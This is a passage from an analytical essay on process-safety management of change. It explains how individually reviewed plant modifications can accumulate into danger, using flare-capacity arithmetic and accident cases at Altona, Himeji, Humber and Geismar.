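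Revalidation is useful here because the word "current" means the team has to compare its analysis with the plant as it now stands. It is also due on a fixed schedule, whereas a change review begins only when somebody submits a request. Its scope therefore includes all three routes to accumulated change: approved changes that are dangerous only in combination, changes that nobody submitted, and creeping change. This does not ensure that teams find them, because neither rule tells the team how to look. Neither requires a list of the changes made since the last revalidation, or an estimate of whether the total risk has risen.

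Revalidation every five years can also miss a temporary change. If revalidation dates are unrelated to modification dates, a two-month bypass like Flixborough's has about a 1 in 30 chance of being in place when a revalidation falls due. The temporary tubing in Marsh's pump accident lasted about three years, so its chance would be about 3 in 5. Revalidation is therefore much better at catching slow accumulation than a bad temporary change, for which the change review is in practice the only defence.

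An analysis can also be consistent with a plant that has very little margin left. If the team correctly records that the pump's outlet now reaches 221 psi, the analysis matches the plant again. The team may recommend restoring some of the margin, and the employer must then resolve the recommendation and document how. But neither rule sets a cumulative limit, so a team that considers a 4 psi margin acceptable can leave it unchanged, and 221 psi will look like the normal pressure at the next revalidation.

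Employers must keep every hazard analysis and revalidation for the life of the process, so the records for a longer comparison exist. The final deadline for initial analyses was 26 May 1997. A plant that met it on the last day and took the full five years before each revalidation would have completed its fifth in 2022, and its sixth would be due in May 2027. The team could then compare thirty years of analyses, but it has no duty to do so.

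The standard also requires employers to certify every year that their operating procedures are current and accurate, and to review them as often as necessary to reflect current practice. This might expose creeping change, because somebody has to compare the written procedures with what people do. But the easiest way to remove a difference is to rewrite the procedure. At Flixborough, that would have meant adding a start-up pressure of 9.2 kg/cm² to the instructions. A new instruction is itself a change to procedures, so paragraph (l) requires a review. That review will happen only if somebody sees the instruction as more than a correction to the paperwork.

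### Europe, the refinery states and Australia

Europe's current law is the third Seveso Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012). It requires operators to have a safety management system that is proportionate to their hazards and the complexity of their organisation, and that includes procedures for planning modifications. If a modification could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards, the operator must review its safety documents, update them where necessary, and inform the authorities in advance. Unlike OSHA, European authorities hear about important changes beforehand, but the operator still judges which ones are important. The directive has no express test for several modifications taken together. As a backstop similar to the American one, sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances must review their safety reports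 at least every five years.

The Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 2015 implemented the directive in Britain and follow the same pattern. The European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025) concluded that installations across Europe were operating more safely, but that conclusion concerns the directive as a whole, not its provisions about change.

British offshore law gives the regulator more power. The operator of an oil or gas installation needs a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the installation is acceptably safe for a stated use. The regulator must accept the safety case before operations begin, and must also accept any revision that makes a material change to it. But modifications too small to be material don't go to the regulator, so a long series of them could escape outside approval. The operator must carry out a thorough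 review of the safety case at least every five years, which is the chance to catch such a series.

California and Washington have added to the federal rule for their oil refineries. Both states' rules cover organisational change, which paragraph (l) does not mention. California's 2017 rule requires an assessment before a refinery reduces staffing levels or changes shift lengths, if the change will last more than 90 days. Even these rules fit a planned cut better than a departure like that of Nypro's works engineer.

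Australia's offshore safety regulations of 2009 come closest to counting changes together. They required an operator to submit a revised safety case if there were reasonable grounds to believe that a series of proposed modifications would significantly change the overall risk of a major accident. The operator might therefore need the regulator's acceptance for a series even if no single modification in it required a revision. The American rules have no comparable cumulative test.

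The Australian test is still narrower than it first appears. The operator has to recognise that several modifications form a series, and "significant" has no numerical definition, so two competent operators could reach different answers about the same platform. The wording also refers to proposed modifications, so it suits ten upgrades planned for next year better than ten unrelated jobs done over the past decade. It doesn't cover creeping change, because nobody proposes it. The test lacks the fixed baseline and number that a cumulative limit would need.

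### Which rules are about to change

Neither of the two American agencies appears likely to add a cumulative test soon. OSHA lists a revision of its process safety standard as future work, but classed it as a long-term action in the official agenda of September 2025. *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026*, a summary by the law firm Orr & Reno, gives the revision the same status and explains that OSHA expects to take no new regulatory action on such items within 12 months. The 1992 wording of paragraph (l) is therefore likely to remain in force for some time.

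EPA is moving faster, and towards lighter regulation. On 24 February 2026 it proposed revising its 2024 amendments, and it accepted comments until 11 May, according to its *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*. The summary in EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) lists the analysis of safer technologies among the provisions that would change, but not management of change. *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), by Spencer Fane, another law firm, says the proposal aims to align EPA's rule more closely with OSHA's standard. The firm expected a final rule before the end of the year, but the proposal was not yet law when it wrote in August. Until a final rule takes effect, plants must comply with the 2024 amendments, subject to each amendment's compliance date.

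## Why can every change pass review while the plant becomes unsafe?

The American rule has no cumulative test, so a plant can comply with it, review every modification competently, and still become unsafe. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007), by specialists from 15 countries, describes a concern that modifications could erode a nuclear plant's safety margins while the plant met every regulatory requirement. AIChE's *Several Small Changes Can Add Up to a Big Problem* (2018) similarly warns chemical workers and calls for an analysis of the risk to the total system. The calculations below show the simple arithmetic behind these warnings. Unless a source is named, they are derived from simplified assumptions and are not published results.

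### Nine additions to one flare header

A flare header is the pipe network that carries gas from a plant's safety valves and control valves to the flare, which burns it. Several units often share one header. It must handle the worst case, which might be a power failure that opens valves in many units at once.

Suppose a flare header can take 500 tonnes an hour (t/h) and its worst-case load is 420 t/h. The site's procedure treats any increase below 2.5 percent of the current load as minor and requires no new flare study for it. Over several years, engineers make nine modifications that each add 10 t/h to the load.

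| Change | Load before (t/h) | Increase over current load | Load after (t/h) | Capacity left (t/h) | Increase over original load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 2.4% | 430 | 70 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 450 | 2.2% | 460 | 40 | 9.5% |
| 8 | 490 | 2.0% | 500 | 0 | 19.0% |
| 9 | 500 | 2.0% | 510 | −10 | 21.4% |

All nine changes count as minor. The eighth uses the last of the flare's capacity and the ninth exceeds it. Nobody in the control room will notice, because the flare works normally every day and the worst case may not occur for years.

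If reviewers accept any loss of margin smaller than *e*, then *n* accepted changes can lose almost *n* × *e*, and a starting margin *m* is certain to survive only *m* ÷ *e* changes. The header starts with a load of 420 t/h and a margin of 80 t/h. The threshold for a minor change is 2.5 percent of the load, initially 10.5 t/h, so the margin is certain to survive only seven changes. The threshold also rises with the load. When the header is full, an increase of up to 12.5 t/h counts as minor, so the site permits larger additions as the margin shrinks.

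A stricter threshold would only delay the problem. At a 1 percent threshold, all nine of these changes would trigger a study, but engineers could still overload the header with 18 changes of just under 1 percent each.

The same difficulty arises with *de minimis* rules, which exempt any risk below a set level as too trivial to consider. Mumpower (1986) argued in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management* that people should judge such a rule by the portfolio of risks it would let accumulate over time, not by how reasonable any single use seems. A discussion by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, uses drinking water as an example. No single chemical in the water might pose a cancer risk above one in ten million a year, but there could be hundreds of such chemicals. If there were 500, each just below that level and acting independently,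 the combined risk would be close to one in 20,000 a year. Mumpower also thought that in most cases a *de minimis* rule does good or at least no harm. That is probably true of thresholds for minor changes too, since most plants could not keep operating without them.

Something like the flare example does seem to happen. Amin, Aloufi and colleagues, who work for Saudi Aramco and the engineering consultancy Smith & Burgess, use the term "capacity creep" for small in-house changes that each remove a bottleneck. Engineers consider a change such as a new control valve trim too minor for a review of the relief system, but these changes can add up to major problems. *A Realistic Approach to Relief Header and Flare System Design* (2015) states in its abstract that after plants have raised throughput and added units, their flare systems are usually inadequate when judged by the conservative methods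 of the original design.

The size of the increase in the example is also plausible. Amin and colleagues calculate that average throughput per American refinery rose by roughly a fifth between 2008 and 2023. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the number of refineries fell by about 16 percent over the same period. If the smaller ones closed, the average would have risen even if the others had changed nothing.

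### The baseline moves with the plant

The flare header loses its margin unnoticed, just as the pump did when it gained 2 psi at a time. The person who reviews the ninth change correctly finds an increase of 2 percent, although the load is now 21 percent above the original design. If *s*₀ is the original load and *s*ₙ the load after *n* changes, each reviewer sees only the latest step, *s*ₙ − *s*ₙ₋₁. No form has a place to record the total margin lost, *s*ₙ − *s*₀.

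Creeping change shifts the baseline without anyone filling in a form, because people ignore each minor change or accept it as the new norm (Gyenes, 2020, *Learning from creeping changes*). *Creeping Changes* (Goff, Wilday and Holroyd, 2015) describes an offshore installation where a scaffolding pole stood directly in front of a nozzle meant to spray water over a pressure vessel in a fire. Scaffolding on old installations can become semi-permanent, and people stop seeing the pole as a fault. Participants in Goff and colleagues' industry workshops thought creeping change was most likely to go unnoticed where nobody had set a clear standard, such as a limit on corrosion. Without a limit, an inspector can only compare the corrosion with the previous year's.

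The method of calculation can also change, and this is harder to spot because the plant looks safer on paper. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency describes operators who could no longer meet the safety criteria with the old conservative methods and switched to more realistic ones. The new methods were often claimed to have "liberated" margin, which the operators then used to increase output. The agency notes that the plant ended up closer to the criteria than before. *A Realistic Approach to Relief Header and Flare System Design* describes the same choice for flares, where a company can either build more capacity or recalculate the load with less conservative assumptions.

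Recalculating is legitimate, since the old assumptions may well have been excessive, but the original plant needs recalculating too. Suppose a better method lowers every estimate for the flare header by 10 percent. The load after nine changes falls from 510 to 459 t/h, which is below 500, and the site might conclude that it has a margin of 41 t/h and no problem. By the same method, the original load was 378 t/h and the original margin was 122 t/h. The changes have therefore used two-thirds of the margin, even if the site decides that the rest is enough.

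### Small increases in frequency multiply

Adding up tonnes works for a flare, but many changes affect how often an accident is likely to happen. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency calculates that frequency as a product:

frequency of damage = frequency of the event sequence × probability that the barrier fails when it occurs

If an emergency occurs once in 10 years and the protection fails once in 1,000 emergencies, the expected frequency of damage is once in 10,000 years. A change that makes the emergency 10 percent more frequent also makes damage 10 percent more frequent. If another change makes the protection 10 percent more likely to fail, the two changes together make damage 21 percent more frequent.

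Twenty such changes raise the frequency by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. Damage expected once in 10,000 years is now expected about once in 1,500 years. The reviewer of the first change would have seen the interval fall from 10,000 years to about 9,100, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates of rare accidents. If the site rates frequencies in bands that each span a factor of ten, even all twenty changes together might not move the accident into the next band.

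The factor of 6.7 assumes that each change raises the frequency by 10 percent of its latest value. This happens when changes affect different terms of the product, or the same term repeatedly. If each change creates a separate new cause of the accident that adds 10 percent of the original frequency, the increases add up and the total is three times the original. A real plant will probably have some of both. Because a probability cannot exceed one, a probability term that starts high also cannot keep growing. Even a threefold increase is a failure of control if nobody has decided to accept it.

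### Changes that are safe only apart

Two changes that are each harmless alone can be dangerous together. Suppose one team takes a high-level alarm out of service for a month, because an automatic trip will still stop the pump if the tank overfills. In the same month, another team overrides the trip, because operators will respond to the alarm. Each team relies on the safeguard that the other has removed. Adding the two assessed risks would not reveal the problem, because each team assessed the risk of its change as small.

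One reason the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency gives for its work is that the cumulative effect of several changes can exceed the sum of their individual effects. Goff and colleagues warn that changes reviewed separately can interact in this way unless reviewers examine the effects carefully. *Operational Risk Assessment*, from Australia's offshore safety regulator, NOPSEMA, covers cases like the alarm and the trip. It says that a company with a plan to compensate for one impaired safeguard must reassess the plan when that impairment occurs, in case another safeguard is impaired too. *Cumulative Risk Guidelines*, from the British offshore industry's trade body, OEUK, likewise warns that managing each deviation separately may not control their combined risk.

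The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of changes. Forty changes form 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Reviewers who examine each change in isolation don't check any of these combinations.

That figure overstates the problem for two reasons. First, most pairs of changes are unrelated. If the forty changes fell evenly into eight units that shared no equipment, services or staff, only 80 pairs would matter. Second, a reviewer can compare each proposal with an accurate description of the current plant. The reviewer then considers the second change alongside the first, the third alongside the first two, and so on, which in principle covers all 780 pairs.

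Units share power supplies and flares, and many changes overlap in time. *Evaluation, Visualization and Monitoring of Cumulative Risk Exposure* (Olusanya, Adeyemi and Olusanya, 2021) describes plants facing a long delay to start-up, where staff modify many pieces of equipment, assess each change individually and add temporary safeguards, often without a view of the combined effect. The paper reports that Britain's HSE advises companies to have some way to determine how such assessments affect one another, but admits this is difficult.

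Reviewers may also study too little of the plant. *Manage Change to Flare Systems* (AIChE, 2020), an article by the consultant B. Karthikeyan, describes a refinery where the HAZOP of a new compressor for recovering flare gas covered the compressor package but not its effect on the flare. Air later got into the stack. Amin and colleagues describe a facility that added a second electrical feeder to make its power supply more reliable. The supply did become more reliable, but because of the same modifications, the failure of a feeder could now overload the flare.

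A reviewer needs an up-to-date description of the plant to find interactions between changes, but can see lost safety margin only by comparing the plant with its original design. A procedure that uses only one of these baselines will be poor at one of these tasks.

### The same nine changes with a fixed baseline

The simplest way to fix the flare procedure is to measure every increase from the original 420 t/h. The first change adds 2.4 percent and still counts as minor. The second brings the total to 4.8 percent, so it and every later change need a full study. This is safe but requires eight studies, and engineers who have to do a full study for every trivial addition will look for ways to classify additions as something else.

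A cumulative limit, which caps the total effect of all changes since a fixed baseline, is more practical. It can be larger than the threshold for a single change. Suppose the site sets it at 40 t/h, half of the original margin. The first four changes pass as minor and bring the load to 460 t/h. The fifth would bring the total increase to 50 t/h, so it needs a full study while the header still has 40 t/h of spare capacity. The site can reject the change, remove some other load, enlarge the flare or knowingly accept a smaller margin. It had the same choices at the ninth change, but by then the header was full.

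The limit is below the full 80 t/h because the count will omit creeping changes and changes nobody submitted. If recorded changes may total *L* and unrecorded ones might reach *u*, the header is safe only if *L* + *u* is no greater than *m*. With a limit of 40 t/h and unrecorded changes of 30 t/h, the true load at the fifth request is 490 t/h, and the study can still reveal this in time. With a limit of 80 t/h, the true load could reach 530 t/h before the study began.

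What happens after the study also matters. Suppose the site approves the fifth change, takes the new load of 470 t/h as its baseline, and allows a further increase of 40 t/h. It has now permitted a load of 510 t/h, and the baseline is moving again, only in larger steps. Any new allowance has to come from the remaining margin, which here is 30 t/h. Allowing half of that would give 15 t/h, enough for one more change of this size.

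Another option is to define "minor" as a share of the remaining margin. With a 15 percent threshold, the first two changes would pass because they use 12.5 and 14.3 percent of the remaining margin, but the third would use 16.7 percent and trigger a study. Minor changes could never use up the whole margin, because each must leave at least 85 percent of what remains, though in time they could make it very small. The rule also requires engineers to know the remaining margin accurately at every step, whereas a fixed limit requires only a record of what they have added.

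All of these rules require something to count. The National Academies observe that risks can be aggregated in many ways, and a plant has the same difficulty. Tonnes per hour work for one flare header, but nobody can add them to lost cooling capacity or the departure of experienced operators. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency solves this by converting everything into frequencies. For each possible accident sequence, analysts multiply its expected frequency by the probability that it exceeds a safety limit, then add the results across all sequences. This captures changes that help in one sequence and hurt in another, and it can capture interactions if the model includes them.

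The method is less good at revealing early losses of safety margin. The agency notes that a sequence makes no contribution if its load stays well below the limit both before and after the change. For the flare, the method might show almost no effect when the load rose from 420 to 430 t/h, and a large one only as the load approached 500. That is reasonable for estimating current risk, but a site that wants to know where a series of changes is leading still needs to measure from a fixed baseline.

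### When one review per change is enough

So far every change has reduced the margin, but real changes sometimes restore it, for example when a plant retires an old unit or fits a larger relief valve. If each change were equally likely to add or remove 10 t/h, forty changes would typically move the load by about 63 t/h, far less than the 400 t/h that forty additions would produce. Even so, the load would have about a 15 percent chance of exceeding 500 t/h at some point.

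Changes are also unlikely to be so evenly balanced. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, economic pressure and the deregulation of electricity markets led nuclear operators to maximise output, in some cases through several small design changes. If three changes in four add 10 t/h and the fourth removes 10 t/h, the average change adds 5 t/h, and the header fills after about 16 changes. A change restores safety only if it restores the margin that other changes have used. The second electrical feeder, for example, made the power supply more reliable but used up some of the flare's capacity.

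A stronger objection is that a competent engineer would check the total. At the ninth change, the engineer adds 10 to 500, gets 510, and refuses the change, without needing a cumulative limit or historical baseline. The objection is correct, so the additive argument fails for any physical limit that somebody checks every time. The invented site got into trouble because its procedure excused minor changes from that check.

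But a flare's capacity depends on several limits. Karthikeyan lists seven things a review should cover after a modification: the back-pressure that could stop other safety valves from relieving properly, the water seal, the gas velocity at the tip, the knockout drum that separates out liquid, the stability of the pilot flame, the radiant heat and the equipment that prevents smoke. At a refinery where all the units shared one flare, reviewers approved a 15 percent increase in one plant's capacity after checking only the knockout drum. They had checked a hard limit, and the drum may well have been adequate, but they learned little about the other six. People may also not think of the flare at all. The abstract of *Will It Really Make That Much of a Difference?* reports that staff do not always recognise that an operational change could affect the relief system.

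Checking the total each time also allows the margin to fall to zero, which is acceptable only if the calculation is exact. If the estimated load could be wrong by 5 percent, the actual load on a header calculated at 490 t/h might be 514 t/h.

Reviewing each change separately is therefore sufficient if all of these conditions hold:

- Every change that affects a limit reaches a reviewer, including gradual changes that nobody proposes.
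- The reviewer compares the resulting total with the limit, however small the increase.
- The starting figure is correct and includes changes that others have approved but not yet installed.
- The limits cover every way in which the changes could cause harm, alone or in combination.
- The limits stay fixed, and far enough from the point of harm to absorb errors in the calculation.

If somebody has just confirmed that a plant is within its limits, the plant is safe no matter how many changes came before. Arguing that the plant is still safe because it was safe yesterday and today's change is small has the same flaw as the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough of them does.

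A company could come close to meeting these conditions for a single flare. It would need an accurate model of the header and a rule that engineers run the model for every added load, with pending changes included. Unproposed changes would still be a problem, which is a good reason to follow Amin and colleagues' advice to revalidate relief and flare designs routinely, starting from current operating data instead of the change records. The frequency of a major accident is harder to control this way because no pipe or valve has a rated capacity for it. Unless the company sets a maximum frequency, reviewers can't reject a change for pushing the total over the limit.

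## What do accident investigations show about accumulated changes?

In the invented example, the flare header filled up because nine similar additions drew on the same capacity. The following four cases are less clear-cut. In each, a change removed something that another part of the process relied on, and nobody recognised the danger in time. A competent review of a single change would probably have prevented most of these accidents, although at Himeji the reviewers would also have needed to know about several earlier changes.

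### Aviation gasoline from Altona, 1999

On 21 December 1999 a Cessna lost power just after leaving Moorabbin airport in Victoria, and the pilot landed on grass beyond the runway. Mechanics found a sticky black substance in the carburettor. Ethylene diamine, an anti-corrosion chemical, had contaminated gasoline from Mobil's Altona refinery and was reacting with copper and brass in aircraft fuel systems. In January 2000 the Civil Aviation Safety Authority grounded every aircraft that might have used the fuel. *It All Adds up...the Impact of Cumulative Changes on Safety and Production* (Kerin, 2022) gives the number as up to 5,000, and Phelan, reporting for FlightGlobal, put it at more than half the national fleet. Nobody was hurt. The fullest account is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Systemic Investigation into Fuel Contamination* (2001).

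The refinery made the main component of the fuel by reacting hydrocarbons in the presence of sulphuric acid. A caustic (alkaline) wash then neutralised leftover acid. Further along, a contractor injected Neutramine D, which contains ethylene diamine, to neutralise any remaining acid and protect a distillation tower from corrosion. Mobil and the contractor assumed that surplus ethylene diamine would leave in the water drawn off at the top of the tower.

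| Date | Change | What people reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | Mobil starts using Neutramine D | Corrosion and salt deposits, but not whether ethylene diamine stayed in the fuel. Mobil had no formal change procedure yet |
| 20 September 1999 | Staff remove one of two caustic pumps because its impellers are badly worn | The condition of the remaining pump |
| 2 November 1999 | The remaining pump fails and staff connect a smaller one | Effects downstream and on the product, in discussions outside the formal procedure |
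| 10 November 1999 | Staff bypass a leaking valve in the caustic system, and the dose of Neutramine D rises from 8 to 25 mL a minute | Acidity, at the usual intervals |
| 12 to 24 November 1999 | The dose rises to 35 mL a minute, then to 40 or more | Acidity. The process engineer accepts the dose, partly because it had been as high before |

The pump swap on 2 November came closest to getting a proper review. The smaller pump was of a different type, so it was not a replacement in kind. Mobil's written procedure recommended a formal review, but the engineers talked the change through instead. The process engineer correctly predicted more acid downstream and a larger dose of Neutramine D, and he expected the product tests to reveal any effect on the fuel. But the contaminated batches passed those tests, because detecting so little ethylene diamine required a special test that did not yet exist.

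Following the formal procedure might not have helped much. The ATSB found that the refinery's hazard studies covered explosions, toxic releases and injuries to workers, but not fuel that passed its tests and was still unfit for aircraft. The engineer's post was also a training position that graduates held for at most two years, so its holder in 1999 had not been there when Mobil introduced the chemical.

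Mobil had a better chance to find the problem in 1991. Ethylene diamine dissolves far more readily in water than in gasoline, but a little always stays in the gasoline. Manufacturers sell it to bind metals as well as to prevent corrosion, so even a little could matter. Mobil never measured how much remained in the product. A test at the highest dose the contractor might use would probably have exposed the problem, but a test while the unit was running smoothly could have missed it if the tower removed less of the chemical during upsets.

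ATSB thought that staff could have managed any one of the upsets, but that together the upsets weakened the operators' knowledge and control of the unit. It also found that Mobil had no effective process for considering cumulative effects. ATSB's chronology lists dozens of faults and adjustments between August and December. An acid analyser kept failing, staff repeatedly bypassed a drier, and the ratio of two feed materials was below its minimum for almost all of October and November.

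Faults in the reactor probably contributed to the contamination, and the dates give this broader account some support. The caustic flow returned to its normal range on 20 November, but sulphate readings, a sign of acid getting through, stayed high, and the dose of the chemical remained at around 25 mL a minute until 20 December. A weak caustic wash does not easily explain that last month. Still, a much shorter chain of events could explain the contamination. ATSB's *Release of investigation report on contaminated aviation gasoline* mentions only a reduced caustic wash, more acid carried over and a larger dose of the chemical.

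Altona is therefore mainly a case of changes that nobody submitted for review, because staff treated them as maintenance or routine dosing. People also handled each change separately. Explaining where all the acid came from required looking at the whole unit, but a single measurement may have been enough to prevent the contamination.

### Himeji, 2012

AIChE based its warning about small changes on an explosion at Nippon Shokubai's works in Himeji, Japan, on 29 September 2012. A 70 m³ tank of acrylic acid exploded, killing a firefighter and injuring 36 people, including 24 other firefighters. The tank held the acid between two distillation columns that purified it.

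Acrylic acid has to stay warm enough not to freeze, but it becomes dangerous if it gets too hot. Its molecules slowly join in pairs, a reaction called dimerisation that gives off heat. If the liquid gets hot enough, the molecules start linking into long chains, and this polymerisation can accelerate out of control. The acid in the tank contained an inhibitor that prevents polymerisation but not dimerisation.

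| Date | Change | Why it mattered on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Staff lower the normal level of liquid to below the tank's cooling coil | A full tank is no longer part of normal operation |
| Unknown | Pumped liquid returns near the bottom of the tank instead of at the top | Liquid above the coil is neither mixed nor cooled |
| Unknown | Steam replaces hot water in the jacket around the feed pipe | The jacket can heat the incoming acid more strongly |
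| Unknown | Somebody removes a steam trap, which drains condensed water from the steam line | Temperature control becomes unreliable |
| 29 September 2012 | Staff stop the flow out of the tank to test the next column | The tank fills to its original level |

Dimerisation heated the warm layer at the top of the tank until polymerisation began. The tank had no temperature indicator, so the first warning was vapour from the vent. ARIA, the French government's accident database, records that an employee noticed it at 1.20 pm. SAFTENG's *FATAL Explosion and Fire at Acrylic Acid Production Facility*, a consultant's summary, puts the explosion at about 2.35, which gave the emergency crews about 75 minutes. They sprayed the tank with water, but the smoke kept them from adding more inhibitor.

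AIChE doesn't say which changes were reviewed. It advises following the procedure even for changes that seem small, which weakly suggests that some weren't. Himeji may therefore be a case of reviewers approving each change separately, of changes escaping review, or of both. According to SAFTENG, the tank dated from November 1985, so the undated changes could have been spread over 27 years, and different people could have made them.

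The original plant had routinely operated with this tank full, so a reviewer who compared the test with the original design would have found nothing unusual about the level. The test was dangerous because it restored one original condition after the others had changed, and a reviewer could have seen this only by comparing the test with the plant as it stood in 2012. For the flare header, by contrast, reviewers needed the original design to see how much margin had been lost.

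One good review of the test could still have prevented the explosion, if the reviewers had asked what else had changed since the tank was last full and had known that dimerisation could heat the acid. AIChE says that nobody resumed recirculation to the top because nobody recognised this hazard. An accurate list of the earlier changes would not have explained the chemistry, but it might have prompted someone to restore the old arrangement.

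### Humber, 2001

On Easter Monday, 16 April 2001, a six-inch pipe burst at the Humber refinery in north Lincolnshire and released a cloud of flammable gas, which exploded less than a minute later. Only 185 people were on site instead of the usual 800 or so, most of them indoors, and nobody was seriously injured. HSE's *Public Report of the Fire and Explosion at the ConocoPhillips Humber Refinery* traces the failure to an elbow whose wall had worn from 7 or 8 mm to 0.3 mm.

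A layer of iron sulphide normally protected the inside of the steel pipe. The refinery injected water upstream of the elbow to dissolve salts that were clogging the equipment. The water washed the protective layer off the elbow, and corrosive substances in the gas then attacked the bare metal. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) notes that this kind of wear is worst where flow is turbulent, such as at elbows, and recommends injecting water through a quill or other device that breaks it into a spray. At Humber, the water entered as a plain jet 670 mm before the elbow.

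| Date | Change or decision | What people reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| About November 1981 | Staff connect a water supply to an existing vent on the pipe | The clogging, in detail. Nobody raised the technical memorandum that the company's procedure required |
| 1992 | A company bulletin warns about steel pipe near water injection points | Other injection points. The corrosion engineer omits this one, believing it is out of service |
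| 1994 | Inspectors find pitting at the injection point | The injection point but not the elbow. They recommend frequent inspections, which do not follow |
| 1995 | Use of the water changes from continuous to intermittent | Nothing |
| February 2000 | Staff change the orifice in the water line to increase the flow | The orifice, in a formal change review. Nobody considers the pipe downstream |
| Late 2000 or early 2001 | Use becomes continuous again | Nothing |

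The only change that received a formal review also went wrong. Staff were confused about the size of the original orifice, so their modification reduced the flow. The review showed that the water system's records were inaccurate, but nobody appreciated how much that mattered.

Different departments believed different things about the same pipe. In 1992 the corrosion engineer thought the water injection was out of use, which was probably wrong, because HSE found evidence that the water ran continuously from the early 1980s until 1995. By 1996 the inspection department believed that the injection point had been sealed off. Yet the operating manual included an instruction to turn on the water when starting the plant, and none to turn it off. A database for tracking corrosion might have helped, but by 2000 entering the backlog of results would have taken nearly 70 staff-weeks.

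Nobody inspected the elbow in 20 years. If it lost metal at a constant rate from 1981, that rate was about 0.37 mm a year, which would have left roughly 3 mm in 1994 and less than 1 mm in February 2000. These figures are rough because the true rate must have varied with the use of the water, but a single thickness measurement on either occasion would very likely have revealed serious damage.

The Humber accident involved both unreviewed change and creeping change. The company never reviewed the injection point or the changes in its use, and the pipe thinned gradually without anyone making a decision. A proper review in 1981 might have led to a quill, a different location or regular inspections. But a review alone could not have stopped twenty years of wear unless people then carried out the inspections. The formal review in 2000 was a second opportunity, because it was about the water that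 was destroying the pipe.

### Geismar, 2013

On 13 June 2013 a reboiler ruptured at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, killing two people and injuring 167. A reboiler is a heat exchanger that boils liquid for a distillation column. The main source is CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016), by the US Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal investigator. The changes form a short list:

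- **1967:** Designers specify a pair of reboilers that will run together.
- **2001:** Williams modifies the plant so that operators can isolate one reboiler while the other runs. The new block valves can also cut off a reboiler from its pressure relief device.
- **After the modification:** Williams relies on administrative controls, meaning rules and procedures instead of equipment, to keep the valves in the right positions.
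- **13 June 2013:** A reboiler that is offline and isolated from its relief device contains liquid propane. Heat raises the pressure until the shell ruptures.

*CSB*, a summary by the consultancy Aerossurance, gives the dates of the original design and the modification. The trade report *CSB Reveals Final Report on La. Chemical Explosion* describes how the propane was heated. Liquid expands when heated, so heating a closed vessel full of it raises the pressure very quickly.

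Burridge (2016) reports findings that the company failed to manage or review significant changes, including the valves and the administrative controls. It also failed to complete a key hazard analysis effectively, or to develop operating procedures that could have dealt with the overpressure. The CSB also lists the pre-startup safety review as a key issue. Any of these safeguards should have led somebody to ask what would relieve the pressure in a reboiler once its valves were closed.

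A reviewer could have answered that question in 2001 from a drawing, without knowing the history of earlier changes. IChemE recommends installing relief valves directly on the equipment they protect. It considers this more robust than relying on operating procedures or car seals, the tagged fastenings that discourage people from moving a valve. It also warns that a single closed valve can leak or that somebody may open it by mistake, which suggests how an idle reboiler might fill with propane.

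CSB (2016) concluded that deficiencies over 12 years had left the reboiler unprotected. The hazard was present as soon as operators could close the valves, rather than accumulating slowly, but 12 years passed before the conditions necessary for the accident coincided. The hazard analysis was due for revalidation at least every five years, so this should have happened at least twice in that period, yet the reboiler was still unprotected at the end of it.

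Geismar fits the route in which changes escape adequate review, and it is the weakest of the four cases as evidence about accumulated change. The administrative controls were meant to compensate for the valves, so the two changes were really one modification and needed a single review, which would have been enough.

### What a view of the whole plant would have added

Most of the reviews that did take place assessed whether a change would achieve its purpose. Mobil checked that Neutramine D prevented corrosion, and the Humber engineers studied how to clear the salts. Both changes worked, but the first caused harm in an aircraft's fuel pump and the second in a bend further down the pipe.

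Kerin interprets Altona as a case of cumulative change and suggests that Delta HAZOP, a technique that looks for the effects of such changes, might have helped to uncover it. It could have done so only if somebody on the team had questioned the belief that all the ethylene diamine left with the water. A team that shared that belief could have studied the whole unit, including every pump and valve, and still approved the fuel.

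A cumulative limit would have helped at Humber and might have helped at Altona, but not at Himeji or Geismar. It would have been simple to apply at Humber, where staff could have measured the pipe wall, compared it with the original thickness, and replaced the pipe at a set minimum. At Altona, a ceiling on the dose of Neutramine D could have forced a discussion in November 1999, though somebody would first have needed a reason to choose a figure. At Himeji, the level never exceeded the original one. At Geismar, there was nothing to add up, because a valve either blocks the path to the relief device or leaves it open.

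Looking at the whole plant helps mainly by giving staff another chance to catch a problem that a bad review missed. Altona had such a chance in April 1999, when dead bacteria clogged fuel filters and investigators found unusually alkaline water (pH 10) in the storage tanks. Ethylene diamine makes water alkaline. Mobil's team recommended testing all the water drained from its tanks, but the responsible staff had received no results by the end of the year. ATSB never established why the water was alkaline, so the tests might have found something else, but they were the best chance of detecting ethylene diamine.

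Staff at Humber could have caught the thinning in November 2000, when a risk study covered the pipe. The study's coordinator left out the water supply, believing it was permanently isolated. Including it would have tripled the study's thinning factor. The study still rated the pipe as high risk, but scheduled its inspection for July 2001, three months after the pipe failed. Even a broad study therefore needs accurate records of individual changes.

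### Why the cases prove less than they seem to

Investigators know which pipe burst, so they can work backwards to the decisions that led to it, which people at the time could not do. In the autumn of 1999 the Altona staff faced leaking hoses, false readings and tripped circuit breakers, most of which had no obvious connection with ethylene diamine. The ATSB observes that continual maintenance and occasional failures were normal at the refinery. To show that an unusual number of changes caused the loss of control, the ATSB would have had to compare those months with similar months that ended well, but its task did not include an audit of the refinery.

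Hindsight can also make an outcome look more certain than it was. HSE calls the Humber failure inevitable without a proper inspection regime, but even the poor existing regime had scheduled an inspection of that pipe. If the wall had lasted another three months, inspectors might well have found the damage.

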